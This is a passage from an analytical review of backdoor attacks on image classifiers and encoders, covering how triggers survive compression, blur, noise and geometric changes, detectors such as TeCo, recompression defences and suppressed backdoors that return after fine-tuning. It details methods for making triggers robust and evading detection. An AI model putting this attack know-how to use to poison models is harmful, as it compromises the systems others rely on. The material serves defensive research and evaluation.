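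The plateau beyond 10 pixels may be unrelated to rotation. A Gaussian blur has two settings, the kernel width and the standard deviation of the kernel's weights. If the standard deviation stays fixed, widening the kernel eventually adds only pixels with weights close to zero, and the image stops changing. If the blur did keep getting stronger, the sign would become a red smear, and a constant ASR would mean that the network assigns many red smears to the speed-limit class. Testing the network on photographs of upright stop signs under the same blur would show whether it does.

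### Colour shifts

A uniform colour shift should be the most durable trigger under JPEG, noise and blur. Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and ImageNet with 5% of the training images poisoned. They chose the shift using particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate solutions step by step towards the best ones found so far. They scored each candidate by how well a surrogate network learned it after a few rounds of training, and penalised shifts that made the images look unnatural.

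The scoring formula contains no compressed, blurred or noisy images, so any robustness must come from the form of the trigger or from how easy it is to learn. The authors report that their attack withstands preprocessing better than existing attacks do. This preprocessing includes image compression and ShrinkPad, a defence that shrinks an image and pads it back to its original size. Neither operation changes an image's overall tint much, so the result agrees with the signal account.

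The calculations assumed that every pixel changes by the same amount of red, green and blue, but the main experiments shift colours in LUV, a colour space designed to follow human perception. The conversion from LUV is nonlinear, so the same shift changes the red, green and blue values of dark and bright pixels by different amounts. The trigger signal $\delta$ therefore includes some of the picture's own detail, which compression can remove, but most of $\delta$ should still be the broad change in tint.

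### Patches in pretrained encoders

Many developers download an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and train only a small classifier on top of it. In the BadEncoder attack, the attacker alters the encoder so that any image with a coloured patch receives an embedding close to that of the target class. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.5% for this attack on uncorrupted photographs of house numbers.

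BackdoorIDS was built mainly as a detector, so its evidence on corrupted triggers is indirect. It blanks out more and more small pieces of an image and records the embedding at each step. A clean image's embedding drifts gradually, but a triggered image's embedding barely moves until the trigger stops working, then jumps. The detector looks for that jump. On uncorrupted images, it caught 95.8% of those with the BadEncoder patch and wrongly flagged 17.4% of clean ones.

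Huang and colleagues then compressed the images at JPEG qualities from 100 down to 20. Detection of the BadEncoder patch stayed stable until quality 20, where the detector missed slightly more triggered images. The ASR, which here counts only triggered images that the detector misses and the model classifies as the target class, did not rise. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trigger had stopped activating at that quality. This is plausible for the additional images that the detector missed, but there were few of them, so the result is not evidence that the patch fails on most images at quality 20.

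A result on uncorrupted images supports this reading of the misses. Against Drupe, another attack on encoders, the detector missed 109 of 632 triggered images. The trigger worked on only 49% of the missed images, causing the model to classify them as the target class, compared with 90% of the images the detector caught.

JPEG quality 20 falls between the first and second severities in ImageNet-C and compresses images more heavily than any severity in CIFAR-10-C. A plain coloured patch that starts to fail only at quality 20 is about as durable as expected from the JPEG calculations.

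BadCLIP attacks the image-text model CLIP with an optimised patch. Detection was stable at first as JPEG quality fell, but failed completely below quality 40. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss of fine detail in large images. An optimised patch may depend more on fine detail than a plain one, which would fit the frequency explanation. But a detector can also fail while the trigger keeps working, which would help the attacker. Measuring the ASR without any detector would distinguish the two cases.

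Noise had almost no effect on detection of BadCLIP, whose images measure 224×224 pixels. For BadEncoder, the detector's false alarms increased slowly, while the undefended classifier's accuracy fell rapidly at high noise levels. The paper suggests that larger images contain more redundancy, which is similar to the advantage that triggers covering more pixels had in the noise calculation.

### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

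Liu and colleagues measured the effect of each benchmark corruption on both clean and triggered images. For corruption type $k$ at severity $n$, written $c_{k,n}$, they calculated the ASR as

$$\text{ASR}_{k,n}=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb{1}\big[f(c_{k,n}(T(x_j)))=t\big]$$

where $J$ is the number of triggered test images, and they calculated accuracy on corrupted clean images in the same way. For CIFAR-10 they used 9,000 triggered images, which matches the test set without the target class. With 15 corruptions and five severities, every backdoored model yields 75 accuracies and 75 success rates.

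They plotted these numbers against severity for models with five different backdoors. On clean images, most of the 15 accuracy curves lay close together and sloped downwards. The ASR curves spread much further apart, because the same backdoor stayed effective under some corruptions and failed under others. The contrast was especially clear for the input-aware attack, in which a network generates a different trigger pattern for each image.

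The pixel calculations predict this broad result. Most triggers occupy a narrow range of spatial frequencies or a small area, so a corruption tends to either miss them or remove them. A photograph of a dog, by contrast, has an outline, fur, colours and a background, and few corruptions destroy all of these.

The accuracy curves may be close together partly because of how the benchmark sets severity levels, since different levels for fog or brightness would shift that corruption's curve relative to the others. The comparison between clean and triggered images is more reliable than the shape of either set of curves, because both kinds of image went through the same corruptions. However, the ASR curves still lack a control showing how often corrupted images without the trigger are classified as the target class.

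### From uneven robustness to a detector

Since triggered images respond less evenly to corruption than clean ones, a defender can corrupt an incoming image in many ways and see how evenly it responds. Liu and colleagues call their detector TeCo, short for test-time corruption robustness consistency evaluation. It needs only the model's final label for each image, and no access to the weights, confidence scores or training data. For a single image it works as follows:

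1. Record the model's label for the image as received.
2. Apply the first corruption at severity 1, then 2, and so on up to 5, and stop as soon as the label changes.
3. Write down the severity at which it changed. If it never changed, write down 6.
4. Repeat this for the other 14 corruptions.
5. Calculate the standard deviation of the 15 numbers, and flag the image if it exceeds a threshold $\gamma$.

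The severities in the following example are invented. Both images start with the label "airplane", but one shows an airplane and the other a dog with a trigger.

| Corruption | Dog with a trigger | Clean airplane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 6 | 3 |
| Shot noise | 6 | 3 |
| Impulse noise | 4 | 2 |
| Defocus blur | 3 | 3 |
| Frosted glass blur | 1 | 2 |
| Motion blur | 2 | 3 |
| Zoom blur | 2 | 3 |
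| Snow | 6 | 3 |
| Frost | 6 | 3 |
| Fog | 6 | 4 |
| Brightness | 6 | 4 |
| Contrast | 3 | 3 |
| Elastic transformation | 2 | 3 |
| Pixelation | 1 | 3 |
| JPEG compression | 6 | 3 |

The numbers for the dog average 4, and their squared distances from 4 add up to 60. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{60/15}=2.0.$$

The numbers for the airplane average 3 and their squared distances add up to 4, giving

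$$\sqrt{4/15}\approx0.52.$$

With a threshold of 1, TeCo flags the dog image and accepts the airplane image. On average, it takes more corruption to change the dog's label, but TeCo does not use this average to decide.

Because the procedure stops at the first change of label, the airplane in the example needs 45 extra calls to the model and the dog 53. An image whose label never changes needs the maximum of 15 × 5 = 75. The defender also has to generate the corrupted copies. Stopping at a lower severity reduces the computation. With severity 1 alone, TeCo needs 15 extra calls, and each recorded number is either 1 or 2. Performance tended to improve with more severities, but on CIFAR-10 the average score for convolutional networks was almost identical for every maximum from 1 to 5, so the difference between triggered and clean images must already be present under mild corruption.

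#### How well it works

The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. TeCo averaged 0.943 across seven attacks, five datasets and four network architectures. The table shows its results for the four triggers that appear most often in this literature. ImageNet200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet with images of 224×224 pixels.

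| Dataset and network | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | ISSBA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileViT-xs | 0.682 | 0.927 | 0.913 | 0.920 |
| ImageNet200, WideResNet101-2 | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.987 | 0.922 |
| ImageNet200, Swin Transformer | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.985 | 0.980 |

A high AUROC is indirect evidence that corruption affects the trigger unevenly. The low value of 0.682 for BadNets on MobileViT-xs is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that corruption affected the patch more evenly or that it affected clean images less evenly.

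Liu and colleagues also ran TeCo with only some families of corruption, and noise mattered most. Averaged over attacks, datasets and networks, the AUROC was 0.78 with only the three noise corruptions, 0.66 with only blur, 0.64 with only weather and 0.54 with only digital corruptions. Adding any one other family to noise raised it to at least 0.90, while the other three families together, without noise, reached only 0.77.

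The useful contrast therefore seems to be between noise and the other corruptions. A possible reason, according to the signal account, is that noise only masks a trigger, whereas blur and JPEG can erase it. A given backdoor might withstand noise and fail under blur, or the reverse. TeCo would detect it either way, but the family averages can't show which pattern it follows.

A test with patches of different sizes gives more specific support for the calculations. On ImageNet200 with the Swin Transformer, TeCo's AUROC was 0.996 for a 7×7 patch, 0.997 for 14×14 and 0.978 for 21×21. The strongest defocus blur in ImageNet-C averages over a disc 21 pixels across, which leaves about 15% of the contrast at the centre of the smallest patch, 62% for the middle one and all of it for the largest. A large patch should therefore survive blur as well as noise, so the model's responses to it should vary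 less between corruptions and be slightly harder for TeCo to detect. The support is modest because the differences are small and come from one network.

The low-frequency attack doesn't escape detection in the same way, even though its smooth trigger has little fine detail and should survive blur and JPEG mostly intact. Averaged over the eight combinations of dataset and network in which the researchers tested it, its AUROC is 0.95, compared with 0.90 for BadNets in the same combinations. Robustness to blur and JPEG evidently isn't enough to make a trigger respond evenly across corruptions. Fog may be one reason, since its haze also varies over broad areas and can mask a smooth pattern.

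TeCo did worse against all-to-all attacks, in which the trigger moves each image to a class that depends on its true one, for example three places further down the list. Its average AUROC on GTSRB fell to 0.775. To output the attacker's label, the network must recognise the original sign as well as the trigger, so any corruption that hides the sign also changes the label. That probably makes predictions on triggered images respond to corruption more like predictions on clean ones.

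#### Limits in practice

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a deployed detector must have one. With the threshold fixed at 1 for every attack and dataset, TeCo classified about 79% of images correctly. Setting the threshold from a small number of clean images raised this to between 86% and 91% on average, depending on the number of clean images and the type of network. Even with the best threshold for each attack on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, TeCo wrongly flagged 12% of clean images on average.

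TeCo flagged about 55% of ordinary images when the researchers ran it on a model with no backdoor, using thresholds taken from backdoored GTSRB models. They propose a test based on this result, in which a defender feeds clean images to a suspicious model and treats a high rate of false alarms as a sign that it has no backdoor. But a defender who runs TeCo on a model without a backdoor may reject half its input. The result also suggests that the even response of clean images to corruption depends on the model having a backdoor.

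TeCo may also misjudge clean images that are already foggy or compressed, because it adds its corruptions on top of the existing damage. The label may change sooner under corruptions that resemble that damage than under others, which could make the image seem unevenly robust. BackdoorIDS raises more false alarms as images get noisier, which shows that such effects occur in at least one detector of this general kind.

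In over 3,000 experiments with representative backdoor defences, Abad and colleagues found that performance on easy datasets often did not carry over to harder ones, which is another reason for caution. In its developers' own tests, however, TeCo scored higher on ImageNet200 than on the easier CIFAR-10.

Attackers who trained their models specifically to evade TeCo lowered its score, but their models usually lost some clean accuracy or ASR. A sufficiently robust trigger could in principle also evade TeCo. If the predicted label stayed the same under all 15 corruptions at every severity, TeCo would record a 6 for each one, calculate a standard deviation of zero and accept the image as clean.

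## When training images are compressed or transformed as well

In the tests so far, the networks learned from intact triggers and were then tested on damaged ones. An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset can't count on the trigger staying intact, because websites recompress uploads, data pipelines resize pictures, and most training code flips and crops them at random. If these changes remove the trigger, no backdoor forms. But if enough of the trigger remains, the network learns the damaged version, and the backdoor can later withstand the same corruption.

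### Triggers lost before training

Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Inevitable Encounters*, studied an attacker who has to store a poisoned dataset as compressed files. They resized every image to 64×64 pixels, added triggers to some, compressed them all, and trained classifiers on the decompressed images. They put the test images through the same codec, the program that compresses and decompresses images. In the main experiments, the codec was Mbt-2018, a neural network trained to compress images.

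They tested WaNet and two other triggers that people are not supposed to notice. FTrojan spreads subtle changes over the image by altering its frequency components, and BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels. All three have a high ASR without compression. With compression, ResNet18, a common convolutional network, gave these rates:

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CelebA (faces, 8 classes) |
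| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTrojan | 5% | 12.5% | 30.6% | 31.2% |
| BppAttack | 20% | 44.2% | 42.3% | 32.7% |
| WaNet | 10% | 77.6% | 72.3% | 79.0% |

The codec made little difference. On CIFAR-10, ordinary JPEG left FTrojan at 10.8%, BppAttack at 43.9% and WaNet at 73.3%, and four other codecs gave results within about five points of these. Changing the network mattered far more. WaNet fell to 16.7% with the smaller MobileNetV2.

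FTrojan probably failed completely on CIFAR-10. Its ASR was between 10.7% and 12.5% on all four networks tested, and a model that ignores the trigger scores about 10% if the test set includes images of the target class. In the all-to-all version of the attack, where a correctly classified image never counts as a success, FTrojan's ASR was 1.1% on CIFAR-10 and 3.5% on CelebA. This supports the same conclusion, although the comparison isn't exact because all-to-all attacks are harder to learn. Much of the 31.2% ASR on CelebA with a single target class may also be unrelated to the trigger.

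WaNet lasted better, as the signal account predicts for a smooth warp.

A poisoned training image can still do harm after compression erases its trigger. A dog labelled "airplane", for example, is still mislabelled once the invisible pattern is gone. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 93.6% without an attack, 88.0% with BppAttack and 84.7% with WaNet. Mislabelled images are a likely reason for the drop, though MobileNetV2 lost only about two points. A buyer might notice a drop of nine points, so compression can make a failed attack easier to notice than a successful one.

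Clean-label attacks, which don't mislabel any training images, did even worse under compression. On GTSRB with ResNet18, two such attacks, SAA and Narcissus, reached an ASR of only 10.0% and 17.3%. They probably still had some effect, since other GTSRB models in the same paper assigned fewer than 1% of images to the target class when neither a trigger nor special compression was present.

Li, Chen and Chen checked that lost detail was the cause by having the codec preserve more of the fine detail in triggered images. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, the ASR rose to 94.9% for FTrojan, 96.2% for BppAttack and 98.4% for WaNet. The clean-label attacks recovered only to 45% and 50%.

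However, the recovery is partly a side effect of the selective compression. When the researchers removed the original triggers but kept that compression, the ASR was still 41% to 48%, even though they had given clean images similar compression patterns to try to prevent this. They conclude that the method mainly preserves the original trigger, which fits the large drop in ASR once the trigger was gone. But the networks had evidently also learned to respond to the compression, so the recovered ASR overstates how much of the original trigger's effect came back.

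### Failure to learn and failure to activate

Compressing both training and test images makes a low ASR ambiguous. The network may never have learned the trigger, or it may have learned one that compression then hides at test time. Separating the two takes four combinations:

| Training images | Test images uncompressed | Test images compressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncompressed | Ordinary backdoor test | Shows whether a learned trigger still activates |
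| Compressed | Shows whether the network learned a trigger | The main design of Li, Chen and Chen |

If the network never learned the trigger, the attack has failed permanently, but a dormant backdoor may still work on the first uncompressed image that contains the trigger.

The test by Li, Chen and Chen mentioned earlier, in which removing high frequencies from triggered test images lowered the ASR, comes closest to isolating activation. Because the network had already learned the trigger, the drop shows that a learned trigger can fail to activate the backdoor. But removing a band of frequencies isn't the same as compressing an image with a codec, and the test doesn't show what a network would learn from compressed training images.

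Xue and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a different trigger, a fixed pattern of Gaussian noise, and reached an ASR of 100% on uncompressed images. Compressing the test images with JPEG at quality 50 cut the ASR to 6.6%. Training was unchanged, so the whole drop came from the trigger failing to activate the backdoor.

There is much less evidence about what happens when the training images are compressed as well. If a network is trained and tested on compressed images, the trigger is damaged in the same way both times, so a mismatch between training and testing can't explain FTrojan's near-total failure. Compression must have left too little of the trigger for the network to learn reliably. The network might still have learned a weak response to what was left, and an intact trigger could produce that response more strongly. Testing the same models on uncompressed triggered images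 would show whether they contain a dormant backdoor.

One experiment in *Inevitable Encounters* degrades only the training images, but it uses an adapted attack whose trigger is designed to survive compression. The codec keeps more detail in some regions of a triggered image than in others, and the resulting pattern is the trigger. Li, Chen and Chen blurred all training images, triggered and clean, before training ResNet18 on GTSRB. A 3×3 Gaussian filter left the ASR at 100% for a coarse pattern and 93.9% for a finer one. A 7×7 filter lowered these to 96.2% and 80.7%. Blurring the training images can weaken a backdoor even when the test images are not blurred, and the effect is larger for fine patterns. These drops combine weaker learning with a mismatch between training and testing, because the network was trained on blurred triggers and tested on sharp ones.

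### Learning the degraded trigger

If the damaged trigger is still recognisable, including it in training should make the backdoor more robust. Xue and colleagues trained their feature-matching attack on triggered images and compressed copies of them. They compared this attack with an ordinary backdoor, using three triggers: the noise pattern, the word "TEST" as a logo, and a TrojanNN pattern, which an attacker derives from the network. The table shows the ASR after JPEG compression at quality 50.

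| Dataset and trigger | Ordinary backdoor | Trained for compression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 6.6% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, logo | 85.6% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10, TrojanNN | 54.7% | 99.7% |
| VGGFace, noise | 11.5% | 81.8% |
| VGGFace, logo | 96.1% | 99.5% |
| VGGFace, TrojanNN | 96.6% | 99.7% |

The gap mentioned earlier, from below 10% to above 97%, applies only to the noise trigger on CIFAR-10. JPEG mostly preserves the broad strokes of a logo, so the logo trigger already worked well after compression. The TrojanNN pattern's success rate fell by almost half on CIFAR-10's 32×32 images and hardly at all on VGGFace's 224×224 faces, although the networks also differed between the two datasets.

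A modest number of compressed examples was enough to make the attack work under JPEG compression. With 1,000 uncompressed triggered images in the CIFAR-10 training set, adding 300 compressed ones gave an ASR of 75.0%, and adding 600 gave 95.0%. Clean accuracy barely fell, from 84.4% for a model without a backdoor to 83.4% in the main experiment.

Every compressed training image carried the trigger and the target label, so the network could have learned to associate compression artefacts with "dog", the target class on CIFAR-10. The paper leaves a serious gap in its evidence by not reporting the no-trigger target rate on compressed images, which would show whether this happened.

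The VGGFace results suggest that artefacts are not the whole explanation. The ASR under JPEG was 81.8% with the noise trigger and 99.5% with the logo, whereas the choice of trigger should hardly matter if compression alone activated the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was close to 99% with all three triggers, so those results don't provide the same evidence.

Networks trained only with JPEG had an ASR of 67.9% under JPEG2000 and 72.4% under WebP on CIFAR-10, and 66.3% and 68.8% on VGGFace. This partial transfer to unfamiliar codecs also doesn't show whether the networks learned a more durable form of the trigger or artefacts that the codecs share, since either could produce it.

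When an attack uses compression artefacts as the trigger, its success depends heavily on which images are compressed. Li, Chen and Chen tested two such attacks, ECA and CBA, after passing triggered and clean images through the same compression. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was only 23.2% for ECA and 27.1% for CBA. They note that this was not the attacks' original setting, and for CBA they used fixed JPEG instead of a compression method tuned together with the classifier.

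### Moved, flipped and shrunken triggers

Geometric changes produce the same pattern of failure and recovery, and the experiments on them are better controlled. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 patch in the lower right corner. Moving the patch by two or three pixels at test time cut the ASR from 100% to below 50%.

The signal calculations can't predict this failure. A patch that moves keeps all its energy and frequencies, and an ideal detector searching the whole image would still find it, but the networks had learned a patch at a particular place. They were also sensitive to a loss of contrast. Darkening the grey pixels of a black-and-grey patch cut the ASR sharply, while brightening them didn't lower it. Fog reduces a patch's contrast too, so a patch may do worse in fog than its remaining signal suggests.

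*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, a longer account of the same work, found that noise had no such effect. Under noise with a standard deviation of 20 on the 0-to-255 scale, a BadNets patch kept an ASR of 100% while clean accuracy fell to 36.4%. General misclassification can't explain all of that ASR. Even if the model got every image of the target class right, it must also have classified at least 29% of the other images correctly, so without the trigger it assigned at most 71% of them to the target class. The trigger therefore raised that rate by at least 29 percentage points, and probably more.

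The team then randomly flipped the poisoned images and randomly shrank them by up to 4 pixels during training. The table gives the ASR for the VGG-19 network. "Blended" here means a small patch at 20% opacity, not a pattern over the whole image.

| Attack and training | Unchanged | Flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets, fixed trigger | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
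| BadNets, transformed in training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended, fixed trigger | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Blended, transformed in training | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Label-consistent, fixed trigger | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Label-consistent, transformed in training | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

Flipping the image does not affect the label-consistent attack because its trigger is symmetrical. Shrinking the image by 4 pixels stopped all three fixed triggers but lowered this network's clean accuracy by about four points. It did not stop any of the backdoors that had been trained with such transformations.

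Padding a shrunken image adds black edges, which the network could have learned as a trigger. To prevent this, the researchers also transformed the clean training images whenever they tested the backdoors against these defences, so the edges carried no information about the target class. The compression experiments by Xue and colleagues lacked this control. The geometric results are therefore better evidence that a network can learn a changed trigger rather than just the traces of the change.

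Even with this protection, the ASR fell dramatically once the test images shrank by more than the 4 pixels used in training. The networks had learned to recognize the trigger only within a range of sizes and positions.

Learning a trigger whose appearance varies also takes more poisoned images. The label-consistent attack poisoned a quarter of the target class, or 2.5% of the training set, while BadNets poisoned 25% of the whole set. The label-consistent attack's ASR on unchanged images fell from 95.6% to 86.0% when training included transformations, and fell further when the transformations could shrink images more.

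The team also printed triggered CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary BadNets model classified all the pictures shown correctly, while the model trained with transformations assigned them all to the target class. There were only a handful of photographs, but the result is what one would expect if distance and framing mostly shift and resize the patch.

Transforming the training images doesn't always help the attacker. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* applied routine augmentation to its training images, using random left-right flips and crops of 2 pixels. This made a trigger in one corner essentially ineffective but improved the success of a trigger repeated in all four corners. A flip moves a single corner mark to the other side of the image, and a crop can cut part of it away. A four-corner pattern looks much the same after a flip and rarely disappears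 entirely.

The single-corner trigger failed, whereas BadNets kept an ASR of 100% under flips and shrinking, probably because the attacks differed in the amount and kind of poisoning. Training on clean-label images does little to make a network rely on the trigger, and in this case there were also few poisoned images from which to learn a trigger whose position kept changing. BadNets used thousands of poisoned images, which the network could fit only by learning the patch or memorising the images.

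Stronger augmentation might erase more triggers. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) reports that modern augmentation schemes reduced the effect of backdoor poisoning in networks trained from scratch while maintaining accuracy. A defender who controls training can choose such a scheme after the attacker has fixed the trigger, which is better than having to use a transformation the attacker has already accounted for.

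### Recompressing images as a defence

Recompression is attractive to a defender because it is cheap and needs no knowledge of the trigger. Li, Chen and Chen tested it on GTSRB with JPEG at three qualities, using FTrojan with its fine detail preserved and two versions of their adapted attack:

| Attack | No recompression | Quality 50 | Quality 75 | Quality 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTrojan, detail preserved | 89.3% | 10.8% | 17.9% | 25.6% |
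| Adapted attack, coarse pattern | 100% | 79.6% | 95.7% | 97.1% |
| Adapted attack, fine pattern | 100% | 73.3% | 88.9% | 96.6% |

Even light recompression removed most of FTrojan's success, but recompression at quality 90 did almost nothing to stop the adapted attack. At quality 50, the model still assigned roughly three of every four triggered images to the target class.

Compression at quality 50 also lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 to 9.1 points. With the fine pattern, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 90.0% at quality 50 and 92.8% at quality 75, but stayed at 99.0% at quality 90. ResNet18 models that the researchers trained and tested on JPEG images reached about 98% on the same dataset. The loss therefore probably occurred because the network had not trained on recompressed images, which is also the case when someone recompresses only incoming pictures.

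Blur and noise had less effect. After a Gaussian blur with a 3-pixel kernel, the adapted attack had an ASR of 98.7% and the model had a clean accuracy of 91.6%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the ASR at 100% and lowered accuracy to 86.9%. It is unclear how strong that noise was, because a standard deviation of 1 would be trivial on a 0-to-255 pixel scale and overwhelming on a 0-to-1 scale. The accuracy suggests a strength somewhere in between. Neither result includes a no-trigger target rate.

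A defender could recover the lost accuracy by recompressing the training set too and training a new model. This is probably the best course against a trigger like FTrojan's, since compression would leave little of it for the network to learn. If a trigger partly survives compression, the network may learn the surviving part during retraining, and recompressing the inputs would then no longer help. The outcome depends on whether the training set contains poisoned images, so it is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning a finished model on corrupted images without triggers.

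Changing the codec is more promising, because an attacker has to guess which one the defender will use. Li, Chen and Chen optimised the Narcissus trigger to survive one neural codec, Cheng-2020, and raised its ASR from 23.5% to 67.5%. With another neural codec, ELIC, the same trigger's ASR was only 11.1%. But the networks that Xue and colleagues trained for JPEG kept about two thirds of their attack success under unfamiliar codecs, far too much for a defender to accept.

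Plain visible triggers are a problem for any version of this defence. The "TEST" logo had an ASR of 86% to 96% after JPEG at quality 50 without any adaptation. Geometric changes stop some of the visible triggers that survive compression, but only if they exceed the range the attacker trained for, and larger changes reduce accuracy more.

The adapted attack leaves traces in the frequency content of images, and Li, Chen and Chen trained a simple linear detector to find them. Averaged over triggered and clean images, the detector was right 86.9% of the time for the coarse pattern, which survives recompression better, and 71.0% for the fine one. Guessing would give 50%. But the detector needs training examples of the right pattern. When trained on the fine pattern, it was right only 60.5% of the time on the coarse one.

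## A reported rise above the clean level after fine-tuning on corrupted images

In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, Shin and Park reported that a backdoor sometimes gets stronger when a model's owner fine-tunes it on foggy or compressed photographs, even though these contain no triggers. One of their networks assigned 48.5% of triggered images to the target class after fine-tuning on clean images, but 98.0% after fine-tuning on mildly compressed ones. Their paper is the main source for the claim that corruption can raise the attack success rate (ASR). However, the comparison changes both the fine-tuning images and the test images.

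### The experiment

In Shin and Park's attack, DeferBad, the attacker suppresses the backdoor, which returns when the owner fine-tunes the model. If the attack works, the ASR is near zero when the owner receives the model and high after fine-tuning.

Shin and Park used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64×64 pixels in 200 classes. They tested three convolutional networks: ResNet18, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, a small network designed to need little computation. They backdoored each network with one of two triggers, either a BadNets patch (3×3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 6×6 on Tiny ImageNet) or an ISSBA pattern that hides a 100-bit message.

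They then fine-tuned the suppressed models under a clean condition and a shifted condition. For the clean condition on CIFAR-10, they used a set that included 5,000 training images held back at the start. For the shifted condition, they fine-tuned on images from CIFAR-10-C or Tiny ImageNet-C with fog, Gaussian noise or JPEG compression at severity 1, 3 or 5. On CIFAR-10-C, those JPEG severities correspond to qualities 80, 58 and 40.

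The attack success rate (ASR) was measured on clean test images after clean fine-tuning and on the corrupted benchmark after corrupted fine-tuning. The tables give the results as percentages, with the three severities in order.

**CIFAR-10**

| Network and trigger | Clean | JPEG 1 / 3 / 5 | Fog 1 / 3 / 5 | Noise 1 / 3 / 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, BadNets | 94.1 | 94.3 / 91.5 / 76.7 | 97.2 / 89.2 / 79.7 | 86.4 / 72.1 / 64.5 |
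| ResNet18, ISSBA | 84.7 | 80.3 / 72.2 / 75.3 | 89.7 / 93.8 / 90.2 | 91.4 / 91.0 / 91.8 |
| VGG16, BadNets | 93.2 | 98.3 / 97.9 / 84.5 | 99.0 / 98.9 / 54.1 | 98.2 / 98.1 / 98.7 |
| VGG16, ISSBA | 48.5 | 98.0 / 98.9 / 99.0 | 95.7 / 97.6 / 99.8 | unreliable (see below) |
| EfficientNet-B0, BadNets | 86.1 | 59.5 / 45.9 / 42.4 | 62.6 / 44.1 / 30.2 | 51.6 / 25.3 / 31.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ISSBA | 58.2 | 61.7 / 59.2 / 68.2 | 68.6 / 58.6 / 37.7 | 59.5 / 63.8 / 67.5 |

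**Tiny ImageNet**

| Network and trigger | Clean | JPEG 1 / 3 / 5 | Fog 1 / 3 / 5 | Noise 1 / 3 / 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, BadNets | 32.7 | 97.4 / 96.2 / 96.4 | 94.2 / 89.6 / 56.7 | 94.6 / 83.4 / 84.2 |
| ResNet18, ISSBA | 82.2 | 96.1 / 95.4 / 95.5 | 97.5 / 95.5 / 97.5 | 95.2 / 77.1 / 57.8 |
| VGG16, BadNets | 27.0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| VGG16, ISSBA | 71.5 | 77.9 / 77.1 / 74.5 | 80.6 / 84.8 / 65.2 | 74.3 / 77.1 / 54.9 |
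| EfficientNet-B0, BadNets | 0.04 | 3.1 / 2.3 / 0.7 | 11.9 / 2.4 / 0.3 | 2.6 / 11.5 / 1.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ISSBA | 16.5 | 16.6 / 18.6 / 7.9 | 15.3 / 7.0 / 5.8 | 31.5 / 42.5 / 37.0 |

Without the unreliable row, the ASR was above its clean level in 66 of 105 comparisons. Many of those rises were tiny, such as from 94.1% to 94.3% for ResNet18 with BadNets. The rises of more than 30 points all came from VGG16 with ISSBA on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 with BadNets on Tiny ImageNet.

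Other results fell just as sharply. EfficientNet-B0 with BadNets on CIFAR-10 dropped from 86.1% to 42.4% at JPEG severity 5 and was below its clean level under every corruption. VGG16 with BadNets on Tiny ImageNet dropped from 27% to zero in all nine conditions. So even if fine-tuning on corrupted images strengthens some backdoors, an attacker could not rely on it.

### Could general misclassification explain the rises?

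Shin and Park did not report a no-trigger target rate, but their accuracy figures put a ceiling on it. In the worst case, every misclassified image comes from another class and ends up in the target class, so

$$\text{no-trigger target rate}\;\le\;\frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{share of images in the target class}}.$$

For VGG16 with ISSBA at JPEG severity 1, accuracy on compressed images without triggers was 86.0%. A tenth of CIFAR-10 belongs to the target class, so at most 14.0/0.9, or about 16%, of the images from other classes were misclassified as the target without a trigger. The ASR was 98.0%, so the trigger added at least 82 percentage points, compared with at most 48.5 in the clean condition. General misclassification can't account for that difference.

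The same calculation confirms the large rise for ResNet18 with BadNets on Tiny ImageNet at JPEG severity 1. Accuracy was 58.2%, so the no-trigger target rate was at most 42% and the trigger added at least 55 points, compared with at most 33 in the clean condition. The calculation is inconclusive at fog severity 5 because accuracy was only 40.8%, so the no-trigger target rate could have been as high as 59%, which is above the ASR of 56.7%.

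This ceiling holds only if the ASR excludes images that belong to the target class. Shin and Park define the ASR as the share of triggered images "misclassified" into that class, which suggests they excluded those images. The suppressed CIFAR-10 models also had an ASR below 1%, and it would have been near 10% if they had included the target class.

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a similar kind of attack, shows how misleading a plain ASR can be under distribution shift. The researchers fine-tuned models on images from three hospitals in Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue with two classes, tumour and no tumour, and tested them on images from a fourth. For one older attack, the plain ASR was 57.0%. The rate fell to 1.9% when the researchers counted only images from the other class whose prediction changed to the target class when they added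 the trigger. Nearly all the apparent success came from images that the model would have placed in the target class without the trigger, many of them correctly.

Two classes make this problem unusually severe, and DeferBad's largest rises survive the ceiling calculation. The smaller ones may not.

### Two changes at once
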